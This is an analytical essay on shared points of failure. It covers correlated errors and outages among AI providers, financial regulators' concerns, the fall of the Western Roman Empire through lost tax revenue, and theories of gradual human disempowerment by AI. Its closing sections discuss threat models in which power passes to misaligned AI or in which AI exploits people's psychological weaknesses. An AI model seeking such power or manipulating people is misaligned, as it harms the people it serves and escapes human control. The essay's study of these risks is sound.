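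The coincidence is less surprising if these services fail often. If each of the three had a noticeable fault on one morning in 20, independently of the others, all three would fail on the same morning about once in 22 years. If each had a fault on one morning in five, this would happen about every four months. The outage is a reason to ask the companies what they share, but it does not prove a hidden link.

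### Models that make the same mistakes

An outage is easy to notice, but a model can also keep running and give wrong answers. A customer might try to catch these by using a second model from another company, but this works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

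Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying the two best models may therefore give a customer less variety than buying two mediocre ones. Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers, and found that a model tended to overrate weaker models because it accepted mistakes that it also made.

People would probably show some of this agreement too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random guessing is a low standard of comparison. The figures also can't be used directly in the hospital example, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the example depends on how likely both are to be wrong at the same time.

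Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used the models, about 20 percent got none. Not all of that is error, because 20 perfect judges would all reject the same 75 percent. But if the models undervalue a good applicant for a shared reason, applying to more firms will not help much.

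### What regulators know about the suppliers

Financial regulators have thought about common causes of failure more than most, because banks have long worried about all making the same bet. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Leitner, Singh and colleagues warned that if AI tools were widely used and came from only a few suppliers, operational risk might rise and some suppliers might become too big to fail. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports that ECB research published in November 2026 found that firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different purposes, such as scoring loans and managing investments.

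Switching models may not remove the shared risk. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that some large technology companies now sell both AI models and the computing infrastructure they run on. A bank could buy models from two companies and still depend on one of them for its data centres. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, describes a related case in the speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*. A Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut, as well as services at several other financial institutions.

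In August 2026 the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". His main worry was that advanced AI makes it faster and cheaper to find flaws in software. An attacker who found a flaw in a program that every bank used could deliberately trigger a common-cause failure.

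None of this shows that banks would stop working without AI. In October 2025 the Board found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made limited use of it for critical functions. That may have changed since, and regulators might not know. The Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that they had trouble judging which AI services were critical, and that few collected data on whether AI was leading firms to act alike.

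### A flaw in shared mathematics

Some components are so widely shared that a customer can't avoid them by choosing another supplier. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Two banks may buy encryption software from rival companies, but if both programs use the same mathematics, both have the same flaw. (The shared component here is the cryptography. AI only found what was wrong with it.)

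CrowdStrike's customers could go back to the software they had the day before, but a flaw in the mathematics leaves no sound earlier version. Everyone who uses that mathematics has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. Both are among the most technically capable companies in the world and know exactly what is wrong. If they need months, a hospital or a water company may need much longer.

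The case is also encouraging in some ways. The two companies believe there is no immediate threat to the public, and a replacement already exists. NIST, the US standards agency, had published "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and rely on different mathematics that does not have the weaknesses. Tainter's theory predicts that a society under strain will cut this kind of spending on alternatives it does not yet need.

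Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the flaws are, because the companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. US agencies gave mixed signals on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information but, in a joint statement with two other bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat.

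### Why these outages ended quickly

None of these outages came close to a collapse in Tainter's sense. The AI services were back the same day, AWS was back within about a day, and nearly all the machines affected by the CrowdStrike outage were back within ten days. The hospitals and airlines lost time and money but kept their staff, their buildings and their way of working.

There are good reasons to expect most AI failures to go the same way. A trained model is a file, so its owner can store copies in several places and load one wherever there are suitable chips. AI companies compete, and customers can often switch between them. The Financial Stability Board noted new providers of open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer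 goes out of business.

Switching providers is harder when everyone does it at once. Suppose three companies handle 40, 30 and 30 percent of all AI work, and each normally uses 80 percent of its computing capacity. If the largest one fails, the other two can take on only 15 of its 40 percentage points, so more than half of its customers' work is left without a provider. Open-weight models don't solve this by themselves, because they need chips too. Keeping spare chips in reserve would solve it, but someone would have to pay for them.

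### Losses that would last longer

In each of the quick recoveries, the physical equipment survived, a working version of the software existed, and the people doing the repairs could still use their own tools. A loss of AI would probably last much longer if any of these conditions were not met.

Destroyed equipment would take longest to replace, because a company can copy a model in hours but would have to rebuild a data centre or a power station. If a war or a disaster damaged the chip factories, or ASML, their only source of the most advanced lithography machines, AI companies would still have their models but too few computers to run them on.

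An attacker might corrupt the backups as well as the working system. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* that Bailey's letter raises the need to restore systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with no usable software left on them. That takes longer than reversing a bad update, particularly if nobody is sure which backups are clean.

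Recovery can also stall if the repair tools depend on what has broken. During the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some of their own internal tools before they could make other repairs, which took them less than an hour and a half. If a grid operator needed AI to restart the grid, and the AI's data centres needed the grid, staff would have to restart one without the other. Their success would depend partly on whether they still knew how to work without AI.

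A model can also become unavailable if its owner goes bankrupt or a government bans it, even though every copy is intact. Engineers can't fix this kind of outage, which would last as long as the ban or the bankruptcy proceedings unless customers found a substitute.

Shared mistakes could do lasting damage even if the models never went down. If several models misread the same kind of scan for two years, hospitals could replace the models in days, but they would still have two years of wrong records and would have to find the affected patients.

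## The fall of the Western Roman Empire and the loss of state revenue

When the Western Roman Empire lost provinces in the fifth century, it also lost revenue that had helped pay for the army that might have won them back. By contrast, the engineers who ended the outages of 2024 and 2025 still had their employers and salaries while they worked. Historians mainly disagree about what caused the first losses and whether Roman institutions had already decayed when the invaders arrived.

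### How lost land became lost soldiers

The empire relied on a professional army and paid for it mostly by taxing farms, which Tainter reports supplied about 90 percent of late Roman revenue. Each part of this arrangement depended on another:

- The army needed taxes to feed, equip and pay its soldiers.
- The state needed the army to hold its territory.
- Tax collectors needed that territory, and the harvests on it, to raise revenue.

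When invaders took a province, or merely burned its crops, revenue fell and the state could afford fewer soldiers to defend the next one. The historian Peter Heather puts this feedback at the centre of his account in *The Fall of Rome* (Ward-Perkins and Heather, 2005), a dialogue with his Oxford colleague Bryan Ward-Perkins. In his own book, quoted in a review on the blog Chicago Boyz, Ward-Perkins explains why the state could not escape it. The army was by far the largest expense, so there was no other large budget to cut, and ancient governments could not borrow large sums in an emergency. He thinks the West lost more land by avoiding battles than by losing them, because its commanders struggled to assemble armies large enough to be confident of winning.

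Whether losing a province weakened the empire's finances depended on which province it was. Tainter notes that Rome raised most of its revenue in the rich Mediterranean lands and spent it on the army in poor frontier areas such as Britain and the Rhineland. The rest of the empire could be better off without a province that cost more to defend than it yielded in revenue.

Suppose an empire has two frontier provinces and four safe ones. Each frontier province yields 10 in tax and costs 30 to defend, while each safe province yields 20 and costs 5. A safe province that becomes exposed to attack also costs 30 to defend.

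| What the empire loses | Revenue | Cost of defence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A frontier province, and the new border is quiet | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| A frontier province, which exposes a safe one | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| A safe province, which exposes another safe one | 80 | 100 | −20 |

Losing a rich, safe province is by far the worst of these, because the empire loses a large source of tax revenue and must also defend land that never needed defending before.

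### From the Rhine to Carthage

In 401 the Goths invaded northern Italy, and the western government withdrew troops from Britain and northern Gaul to stop them. A few years later the Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine into unprotected Gaul. By about 420 the Visigoths held Aquitaine, in south-western Gaul, and the Vandals and Alans were in Spain. In *Why Did Rome Fall?*, a History Today forum with Lea Niccolai and two other historians, Heather estimates that by 425 the West had lost half its central field army and was getting no revenue from a quarter of its provinces.

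North Africa was still intact. It exported huge amounts of grain and olive oil, and a single legion had been enough to protect it. *History of the Later Roman Empire* (Bury, 1923) describes in detail how the West lost it. The government at Ravenna suspected Boniface, its commander in Africa, of wanting to rule there himself, and sent one army against him in 427 and another in 428. In Bury's version, Boniface then invited the Vandals to Africa as allies and offered them a share of the land.

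The Vandals crossed from Spain to Africa in May 429 with about 80,000 people, perhaps 15,000 of them fighting men. The Roman field army in Gaul had nearly 45,000 men on paper, but it was busy with the Visigoths and Franks. The Vandals defeated Boniface, who had by then made peace with Ravenna, and beat him again after he received reinforcements from Italy and Constantinople. A treaty in 435 left them the poorer western part of Roman Africa. Their king, Gaiseric, broke it and took Carthage on 19 October 439. Under a new treaty in 442, the empire took back much of the poorer land and gave up the richest provinces.

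The capture of Carthage also exposed Italy to attack, as in the last row of the table. Gaiseric had a fleet, so the government fortified Rome and Naples and recalled its chief general, Aetius, and his army from Gaul. The eastern emperor sent ships to recover Carthage in 441, but called them back when the Huns invaded his territory.

In 444 the western government admitted that its treasury could not meet necessary expenses. It needed recruits but couldn't feed and clothe the regiments it already had. A soldier cost 30 solidi (gold coins) a year. Under a new tax, each senator of the highest rank had to pay for three soldiers, and each of the lowest rank for a third of one. Another new tax took one twenty-fourth of every sale, so supporting one soldier required 720 solidi of sales a year. Bury thinks the rich senators of Italy could have afforded far more. If he is right, the loss of provinces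 caused only part of the shortage, and the rest came from the government's weakness towards its own elite.

According to Tainter, the regular army dwindled to nothing in the twenty years after 455 as its recruiting ground shrank to Italy. A joint fleet from East and West tried to retake Carthage in 468 and failed. Garrick-Mason, reviewing Heather's book on the fall, treats that expedition as the last real chance to save the Western Empire. By 476 the government relied almost entirely on barbarian troops and could not pay them. They asked for land in Italy instead, and when the government refused, they mutinied and made Odoacer their king.

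The revenue feedback explains this acceleration well, but it needs a first loss to start it. Each step also did not inevitably lead to the next. The Vandals could be beaten, since an eastern army retook Africa from them in the sixth century.

### When conquest stopped paying

Tainter begins some six centuries earlier, when war was profitable and conquered peoples in effect paid for the next conquest. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and were able to stop taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in western Anatolia, in 130 BC raised the state's budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and the conquest of Syria in 63 BC raised it to 340 million.

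These gains ended because the remaining neighbours were either too strong, like Persia, or too poor to repay the cost of an invasion. Augustus, the first emperor, largely stopped expanding the empire, and later additions such as Britain probably never paid for themselves. From then on the empire had to cover its costs from each year's harvest, and the costs grew. Augustus kept 25 legions, and by the early third century there were 33. The army had just over 300,000 men before 235, about 400,000 in 284 and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. The emperor Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, may also have doubled the size of the civil administration. Tainter argues that the marginal return on this spending was very low because it only preserved what Rome already had, without adding land or increasing harvests.

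Taxpayers bore the expense. One contemporary complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. Under Diocletian's system, owners owed tax on their land even if nobody was farming it, and a village went on paying for its original number of residents after some had died or left. Peasant landowners owed about a third of their crop in tax. In 422, more than a third of the imperial estates in one African province were deserted, as were more than half in a neighbouring province.

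Tainter blames overtaxation for the abandonment of farmland. Exhausted soil can't be the general explanation, because farmers abandoned land just as often in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year. A shortage of workers doesn't fully explain it either, since some owners gave up estates that still had workers. He therefore sees a second feedback loop, which began before the invasions. High taxes drove farmers off the land, and the government then had to collect more tax from those who stayed.

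Some of Tainter's own figures are hard to reconcile with a long decline. Rome's revenue more than doubled between the middle of Augustus's reign and that of Vespasian in the 70s AD, even though the empire had added little profitable land. When the emperor Antoninus Pius died in 161, nearly a century and a half after Augustus, he left a surplus of 675 million denarii, about two years' revenue at Vespasian's level. His successor, Marcus Aurelius, used it up on wars with Germanic tribes during a severe plague.

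Heather disputes the later part of the story as well. He holds that total output was higher in the fourth century than at any other time in Roman history, which is hard to reconcile with a countryside ruined by taxes. Deserted estates in a few provinces don't disprove this, because production could have grown elsewhere. But Heather also believes that by 300 the state had used up most of its spare capacity to tax to pay for a larger army against Persia. He and Tainter agree that the empire had little reserve left when the Goths arrived. Tainter sees this as the natural outcome of an empire that had stopped profiting from growth, whereas Heather attributes it to the new threat from Persia.

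### What the debased coins show

The best-known part of Tainter's evidence is the denarius, the silver coin in which Rome paid its soldiers. Nero began adding more base metal in AD 64, and later emperors added much more. By the 260s the antoninianus, a newer coin with a face value of two denarii, was less than 5 percent silver. Tainter regards debasement as a hidden tax. Emperors who couldn't cover their costs made more coins from the same amount of silver, and the public later paid through inflation.

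Butcher, in *Debasement and the decline of Rome*, accepts that the silver disappeared but questions how historians have interpreted this. He argues that modern monetary disasters, such as the collapse of the rouble after the Russian Revolution, have coloured their view of Rome. The main debasement took place between 194 and 270, but the surviving price records show no matching inflation. A rapid rise in prices in Egypt dates from 274–5, after most of the silver had gone. Tainter concedes that good data are lacking for the early third century, and he relies on the example of a slave whose price rose from 500 denarii to 2,500. Butcher also cites scholars who deny that every debasement was meant to cover a deficit. A mint might, for instance, use less silver because silver had become more expensive.

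Tainter's figures on army pay help to show why prices matter so much here.

| Emperor | Silver in the denarius | Legionary's yearly pay | Pay in pure silver denarii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus (27 BC–AD 14) | about 100% | 225 | 225 |
| Domitian (81–96) | 91% | 300 | 272 |
| Marcus Aurelius (161–180) | 76% | 300 | 229 |
| Septimius Severus (193–211) | 58% | 400 | 233 |

A soldier under Severus received 78 percent more coins than a soldier under Augustus, but only about 4 percent more silver. The coins had also become lighter, so the actual gain in silver was smaller or absent. If prices had risen in step with the debasement, the raise added little or nothing to what he could buy. But if prices had risen less, Severus gave his troops a real raise with little or no extra silver, which looks more like skilful management than bankruptcy.

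Butcher's essay is mainly a history of how scholars came to believe in a monetary collapse. It offers no alternative account of Roman finances and does not challenge Tainter's evidence about taxes and the size of the army. Inflation did eventually become very high. Wheat that cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301 and cost over 10,000 in Egypt by 338. But the state also introduced the gold solidus, which kept its value for seven centuries, and by the end of the fourth century it had fully converted payments in kind into gold. The treasury's shortage in 444 was of gold, so the debasement of silver two centuries earlier is at most a distant cause.

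### A model of soldiers, land and silver

Roman and Palmer (2019), in *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, tried to capture the connection between armies, conquest and coinage in a few equations. They used published estimates of army size, territory and the number of silver coins, along with Tainter's figures on debasement. The army and territory records run from 500 BC to AD 500. With x for the number of soldiers, y for the territory in square kilometres and s for the share of silver in a coin, the central equations are:

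- Yearly change in x = 1,142 × (s/0.5 − 1)
- Yearly change in y = 326 × (x/200,000 − 1) + 14,276 × (s/0.5 − 1)
- Yearly change in s = 0.002856 × (1 − y/2,500,000)

In Roman and Palmer's model, the silver content of coins represents how profitable conquest is. When coins are 80 percent silver, the army grows by about 685 men a year, and when they are 30 percent silver, it shrinks by about 457. Territory grows and shrinks in much the same way. Once the empire exceeds 2.5 million square kilometres, further land is no longer profitable and the silver content falls. At 4 million, it falls by about 17 percentage points in a century. Roman and Palmer add the division of the empire in 395 manually, as a sudden loss of 55 percent of the army and territory.

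The model's curves follow the data closely, but this is weak evidence for its mechanism. Roman and Palmer had noticed that the records look like sine and cosine waves, and worked backwards to equations that produce such waves. One full cycle lasts 1,100 years, longer than the record, so the model can be compared with only one rise and fall. Roman and Palmer acknowledge that a good match doesn't make a model historically accurate.

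The army figures are also in dispute. The wave that Roman and Palmer fitted to their estimates can be compared with the numbers that Tainter relies on:

| Date | Army in the model | Army according to Tainter |
|---|---|---|
| 235 | 388,000 | just over 300,000 |
| 284 | 362,000 | 400,000 |
| Shortly before the division of 395 | 262,000 | about 650,000 |

In the model, the army shrinks by a third over the same period in which Tainter says it doubled and ruined the taxpayers. Both accounts link Rome's decline to falling returns on conquest, but they disagree about whether the army, Rome's largest expense, grew or shrank.

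The model also lacks the feedback that drove the losses of the fifth century. It has no variable for tax revenue, and in its equation for silver, losing land raises the coins' silver content. The model's coinage therefore recovers after the division of 395, which Roman and Palmer point out did not happen. They recommended halving the army and the territory in 171 and holding the coinage at 50 percent silver. But the model treats every square kilometre as equal, so it can't distinguish giving up Britain from giving up Africa.

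*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to a range of land and sea empires, and attributes the decline to the rising costs of complexity. Using several empires is better than using one, but a shared curve is stronger evidence that empires decline than it is for this explanation of the decline.

### Invasion, civil war, plague and climate

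Invasion is the simplest alternative to Tainter's explanation. According to The New York Review of Books, A. H. M. Jones, whose figures Tainter often uses, considered the barbarians the biggest single cause, especially in the West. Heather agrees, and argues that the invaders had become so strong because centuries beside a rich and aggressive empire had pushed the Germanic peoples into forming larger groups. The Huns then drove many of them across the frontier within a generation. Heather's explanation is therefore also structural, but the most important structure in it was outside the empire.

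Ward-Perkins gives more weight to chance. His view is close to Bury's, which Tainter summed up as "just bad luck" (quoted in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*). Tainter's view that a fatal shock was bound to come eventually doesn't explain why the West fell in the fifth century rather than the eighth.

Merelo-Guervós (2026), in *All edges lead to Rome*, counted links between the places that minted coins and the places where people later found them. Italy's links with the outside world fell by 95 percent after a break that the analysis dates to 402. He attributes the break to the Roman defeat at Hadrianople in 378 and the withdrawal from Britain. If the date is right, Italy was losing its connections before the Rhine crossing and long before the fall of Carthage. But the date is uncertain, because the break moved to 363 when he added a measure of how varied the sources of coins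 were, and to 376 when he used that measure alone. Coins also travelled with soldiers' pay, so fewer links could reflect less government spending as well as less trade.

The evidence for civil war as a cause of the collapse is strongest in Africa, where the government was fighting its own commander in the year before the Vandals landed. In 432, while the Vandals were overrunning Numidia, Boniface and Aetius fought each other in battle in Italy. Adrian Goldsworthy's *How Rome Fell* (2009) argues that such internal struggles were the main cause. But the empire had already survived a worse period, between 235 and 284, when there were at least 27 recognised emperors and more than 50 usurpers. Civil war probably did more harm in the fifth century because foreign armies were already inside the frontier to exploit it. In the History Today forum, Douglas Boin blames another political failure, the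 refusal to give the Goths citizenship and a secure place in Roman society.

Kyle Harper made the fullest recent case for disease and climate as causes of the fall in *The Fate of Rome* (2017). A plague that began in 165 or 166 lasted about 15 years and killed a quarter to a third of the people in some areas, and another struck between 250 and 270. Tainter agrees that the population never recovered, which would have left the later empire short of farmers and recruits. But *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026), a study of trade routes in the eastern Mediterranean, finds that the network recovered from the first plague, and concludes that disease was important but not sufficient. The study covers the part of the empire that survived, so the West may have done worse. The second plague ended more than a century before the West began to lose its provinces.

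As part of his argument about climate, Harper says that a drought on the Eurasian steppe helped push the Huns west. If he is right, climate helped cause the invasions, and Heather's account of their effect on Roman revenue could still be correct.

### Why the East lasted

The eastern half of the empire had similar laws, taxes and armies but lasted almost a thousand years longer. A convincing explanation of the western collapse therefore has to include something that was absent or weaker in the East.

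To explain why the West fell and the East survived, Tainter points out that the West had about a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. He fits this into his theory by arguing that the same institutions brought a higher return in the East, because its richer population could pay for them more easily. The argument is consistent, but the differences in wealth and borders are reason enough to expect the East to do better, even without a theory of complexity. Tainter also argues that the East could not collapse, because its strong neighbours left no power vacuum.

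Ward-Perkins denies that the East was structurally stronger than the West. Well over two-thirds of the East's tax base probably lay in Anatolia, the Levant and Egypt, behind a narrow strip of sea that the Goths and Huns never crossed in large numbers. The Balkans suffered badly, but the safe provinces kept paying taxes. He adds that the East needed peace with Persia and freedom from civil war. This closely fits the revenue feedback, because the East lost the use of exposed land but kept its rich interior, while the West lost Africa.

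Heather's account depends even more on the peace with Persia. He says that the East had to keep about a third of the empire's forces on the Persian frontier. If Persia had attacked in strength while the Huns were raiding the Balkans, the East might have fallen too. Niccolai says the fates of East and West were connected, because after Constantine founded his new capital in 330, Constantinople drew wealth and trade away from the West, which became too poor to hold its frontiers.

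Plague and climate are weaker explanations unless they hit the West harder, because a shock common to both halves of the empire can't by itself explain why only one fell. Roman and Palmer leave out the East. Their equations contain nothing specific to the West, and both halves had inherited the same debased silver, so their model doesn't explain why the East outlived the West.

The East came under greater strain in the seventh century, when it lost its own safe provinces. From the revenue feedback alone, one would expect a collapse like the West's, but the East paid its soldiers partly in land, which reduced the tax it needed to keep an army. The western government had refused its troops' demand for land in 476, but by then it had little left besides Italy, and the troops could overthrow it. A state can break the feedback by finding a cheaper way to support its soldiers while it still has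 land to give them.

### What had decayed

The Roman civil service was larger in the fifth century, when it had more than 30,000 officials, than in the second. "Institutional decay" is therefore a poor description if it means that the government was withering away. Some institutions outlived the western state. The Germanic kings at first kept much of the Roman administration, and the Senate in Rome was still meeting in 603.

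Decay can mean, more specifically, that a government loses information it needs. Census registration in Egypt stopped after 250, although the province had escaped most of the fighting. But Diocletian's officials later surveyed the land again, and he was the first emperor able to adjust the yearly tax rate to expected spending. The state had therefore repaired this decay more than a century before the West fell.

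It can also mean that officials abuse their powers and nobody corrects them. In his *Res Gestae*, the fourth-century historian Ammianus Marcellinus describes tax collectors who drove distinguished families abroad and others into prison or suicide, while the emperor Valentinian I heard nothing of it. He also writes that Julian, a few years before he became emperor, blocked a special levy because earlier ones had ruined whole provinces. These accounts show that abuses existed and that some officials resisted them, but not whether abuse was becoming more common.

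Laws provide somewhat better evidence. Between 319 and 398, emperors issued at least 22 laws about soldiers' sons who were trying to avoid military service. The repetition probably means that the government was failing to enforce them.

Many explanations for the fall of Rome are only labels. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 that people had given, including egoism and a lack of dignity. Roman and Palmer reprint and classify his list. Nobody has measured Roman egoism, and writers tend to find it in the fifth century because they already know that the Western Empire fell.

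The best-documented failure of a western Roman institution came in 444, when the treasury admitted that it could not support the existing army. Carthage had fallen five years earlier, so the shortage of money was as much a result of territorial losses as a cause of them. The government's failure to collect more tax from its richest senators is more plausibly an example of internal decay, but it isn't clear that earlier emperors would have had more success.

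## How AI could weaken the dependence of institutions on people

The Western Roman Empire could not replace its soldiers once it had lost the taxpayers who paid for them. A government that drew its income and security from AI could avoid that problem, and might survive losing the support of most of its people. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) considers this a danger because institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.

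### What people have to bargain with

In this account, states and firms have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough consent to govern without constant force. An employer who treated staff badly lost them to a rival, and a king who ruined his farmers collected less tax. Elections and laws matter too, but they work partly because people can do damage by refusing to cooperate.

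AI that does the same work more cheaply would weaken this pressure even if nobody intended it and no AI system sought power. The danger is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a firm that refused to automate would mostly lose business to firms that did.

In the economy, people would lose wages first. They would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies would also hand over decisions about lending, hiring and investment to AI, until few people had a say in what the economy produced.

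The effect on culture is less obvious. In the past, a community whose customs left its members too sick or too few to work tended to lose ground to its neighbours, which limited the spread of the most harmful ideas. That limit weakens if production no longer depends on healthy people. AI may also produce most of what people read and watch, and could learn to exploit their psychological weaknesses.

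A state that lived on AI revenue would lose its reason to keep citizens productive and content. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' labour. The comparison is useful, but the paper is wrong to say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. A state funded by AI might do the same, and its people would have little power to object if the spending stopped.

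The paper's remedy is for governments to tax AI use, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's history suggests that the timing matters, since the country was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one. But the tax would replace only lost revenue. A government that relied on it would still depend more on AI companies and less on workers.

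Rome's revenue fell when it lost taxpayers, but a state could also collect more revenue while relying less on taxes from workers. Suppose a state taxes wages at 25 percent and all other income at 15 percent. If wages make up half of national income, the state collects 20 percent of that income, and workers supply five-eighths of the revenue. If wages fall to a tenth of national income, the state collects 16 percent, and workers supply less than a sixth of the revenue. If national income has doubled in the meantime, the state collects 60 percent more revenue than before.

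Losses in one area can also speed up losses in the others. The owners of automated firms might spend some of their growing income on political campaigns and news outlets. If that made voters and politicians less wary of automation, more workers would lose their jobs and have less money to oppose the next change. Kulveit and colleagues think such loops could make the loss of influence effectively irreversible.

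The claim that AI will permanently disempower people is much stronger than the claim that people will come to depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. People in a society that leaves most of its work to AI do not meet that definition if they can still challenge decisions and change the rules.

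### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the theory, accepts much of the argument that ordinary citizens would lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages fell to zero, people would still own the companies and data centres, so the income from AI's work would go to them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. AI might make most songs and films, but people would still choose which ones to pay for.

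In the notes, the writer also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if their systems did as they were told and warned them truthfully of the danger. The writer guesses that universal disempowerment by well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people did not want it to have.

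This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers most people little reassurance because, as conceded in the notes, only a small fraction of people own much capital. The safeguards also depend on one another. Taxes on AI help ordinary people only if the state still answers to them. That requires voters who can organise and understand what is happening, which depends on culture. People are supposed to influence culture through their spending, but by then much of their income may come from the taxes. If all the safeguards weaken together, none can be relied on to compensate for the others.

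### Harms that combine before a shock

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work very well, but no longer for people. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, the institutions themselves break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* explains how this could happen. A fault or an abuse of AI damages one part of society, and the damage spreads to the parts that depend on it. Damage from several sources then combines, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, one more disturbance changes the whole system abruptly.

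Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political and corporate resistance has kept basic-income payments too low. The richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Governments watch people constantly, and criminals break into household devices.

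An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI trading, collapse. People riot, and years of growing distrust hamper efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The earlier harms matter because they have destroyed things people need in an emergency, such as savings, reliable news and trust in officials.

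The scenario is a poor test of the theory, however, because its trigger is too large. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is fragile enough, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A smaller trigger, such as a blackout that a country had once handled easily, would make the effect of the accumulated damage clearer.

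She also has to explain why the survivors could not rebuild as people did after earlier collapses. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

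Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also expect trouble to come from conflicts within society. They argue that societies have survived with contradictory aims, such as economic growth and environmental protection, because slow decisions and separate institutions kept the conflicts from becoming severe. AI would speed up decisions and link institutions more closely, leaving less time to adjust. If this argument is right, many institutions could break down before they can run without people.

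### When withdrawing support no longer works

In Tainter's account, people who get too little from a complex society can leave it or stop supporting it, and the hierarchy collapses because it depends on what they produce. If AI does the producing instead, their withdrawal threatens the hierarchy much less. Institutions could then fail most of the population for a long time without collapsing. This inference combines Tainter's theory with that of Kulveit and colleagues. No ancient case can test it, because every ancient hierarchy relied on human labour.

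Suppose a hierarchy needs 60 percent of a society's current output to survive. If people produce 90 percent of the output and AI produces the rest, a total strike leaves the hierarchy with 10 percent, and it falls. If people produce only 30 percent, the hierarchy still has 70 percent during a strike and survives. Its rulers would still have a reason to bargain, because they would lose nearly a third of the output. They would have very little reason to bargain if people produced only 3 percent.

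A group's share of output can understate its bargaining power. The people who repair power lines earn a tiny part of national income, but almost everything would stop without them. As long as AI cannot do some essential job, the people who do it could halt the system by refusing to work. Everyone else would depend on their willingness to use that power for the common good.

The Roman state twice reduced its dependence on its citizens, and both cases are partly comparable to AI. Plunder once let it stop taxing them, but it still needed them as soldiers. The western government later relied on barbarian troops instead, and those troops overthrew it. Rulers who replace their people may come to depend on the replacement. AI would free them from that dependence only if it had no demands of its own and they controlled the chips and electricity it ran on. Otherwise, power might pass to misaligned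 AI or to the companies that own the data centres.

If rulers kept control, the result could be worse for many people than an ancient collapse. Tainter thought that collapse could leave people better off, but they would lose that way out under a hierarchy that could survive without them.

### Conflict and public reaction

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues imagine a public that hardly reacts. He says their accounts include reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, but leave out balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a response that limits it. People form opinions about new technology, organise for and against it, and sometimes fight over it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers displaced by AI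 may be highly skilled professionals, who could be better at organising.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a long history of protecting workers and may cushion job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it. Within a country, people whose living depends on AI might form one political bloc, and those who have lost work or independence might form another. The conflict could begin before AI can replace most workers, because people act on what they expect. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could redirect or stop AI development.

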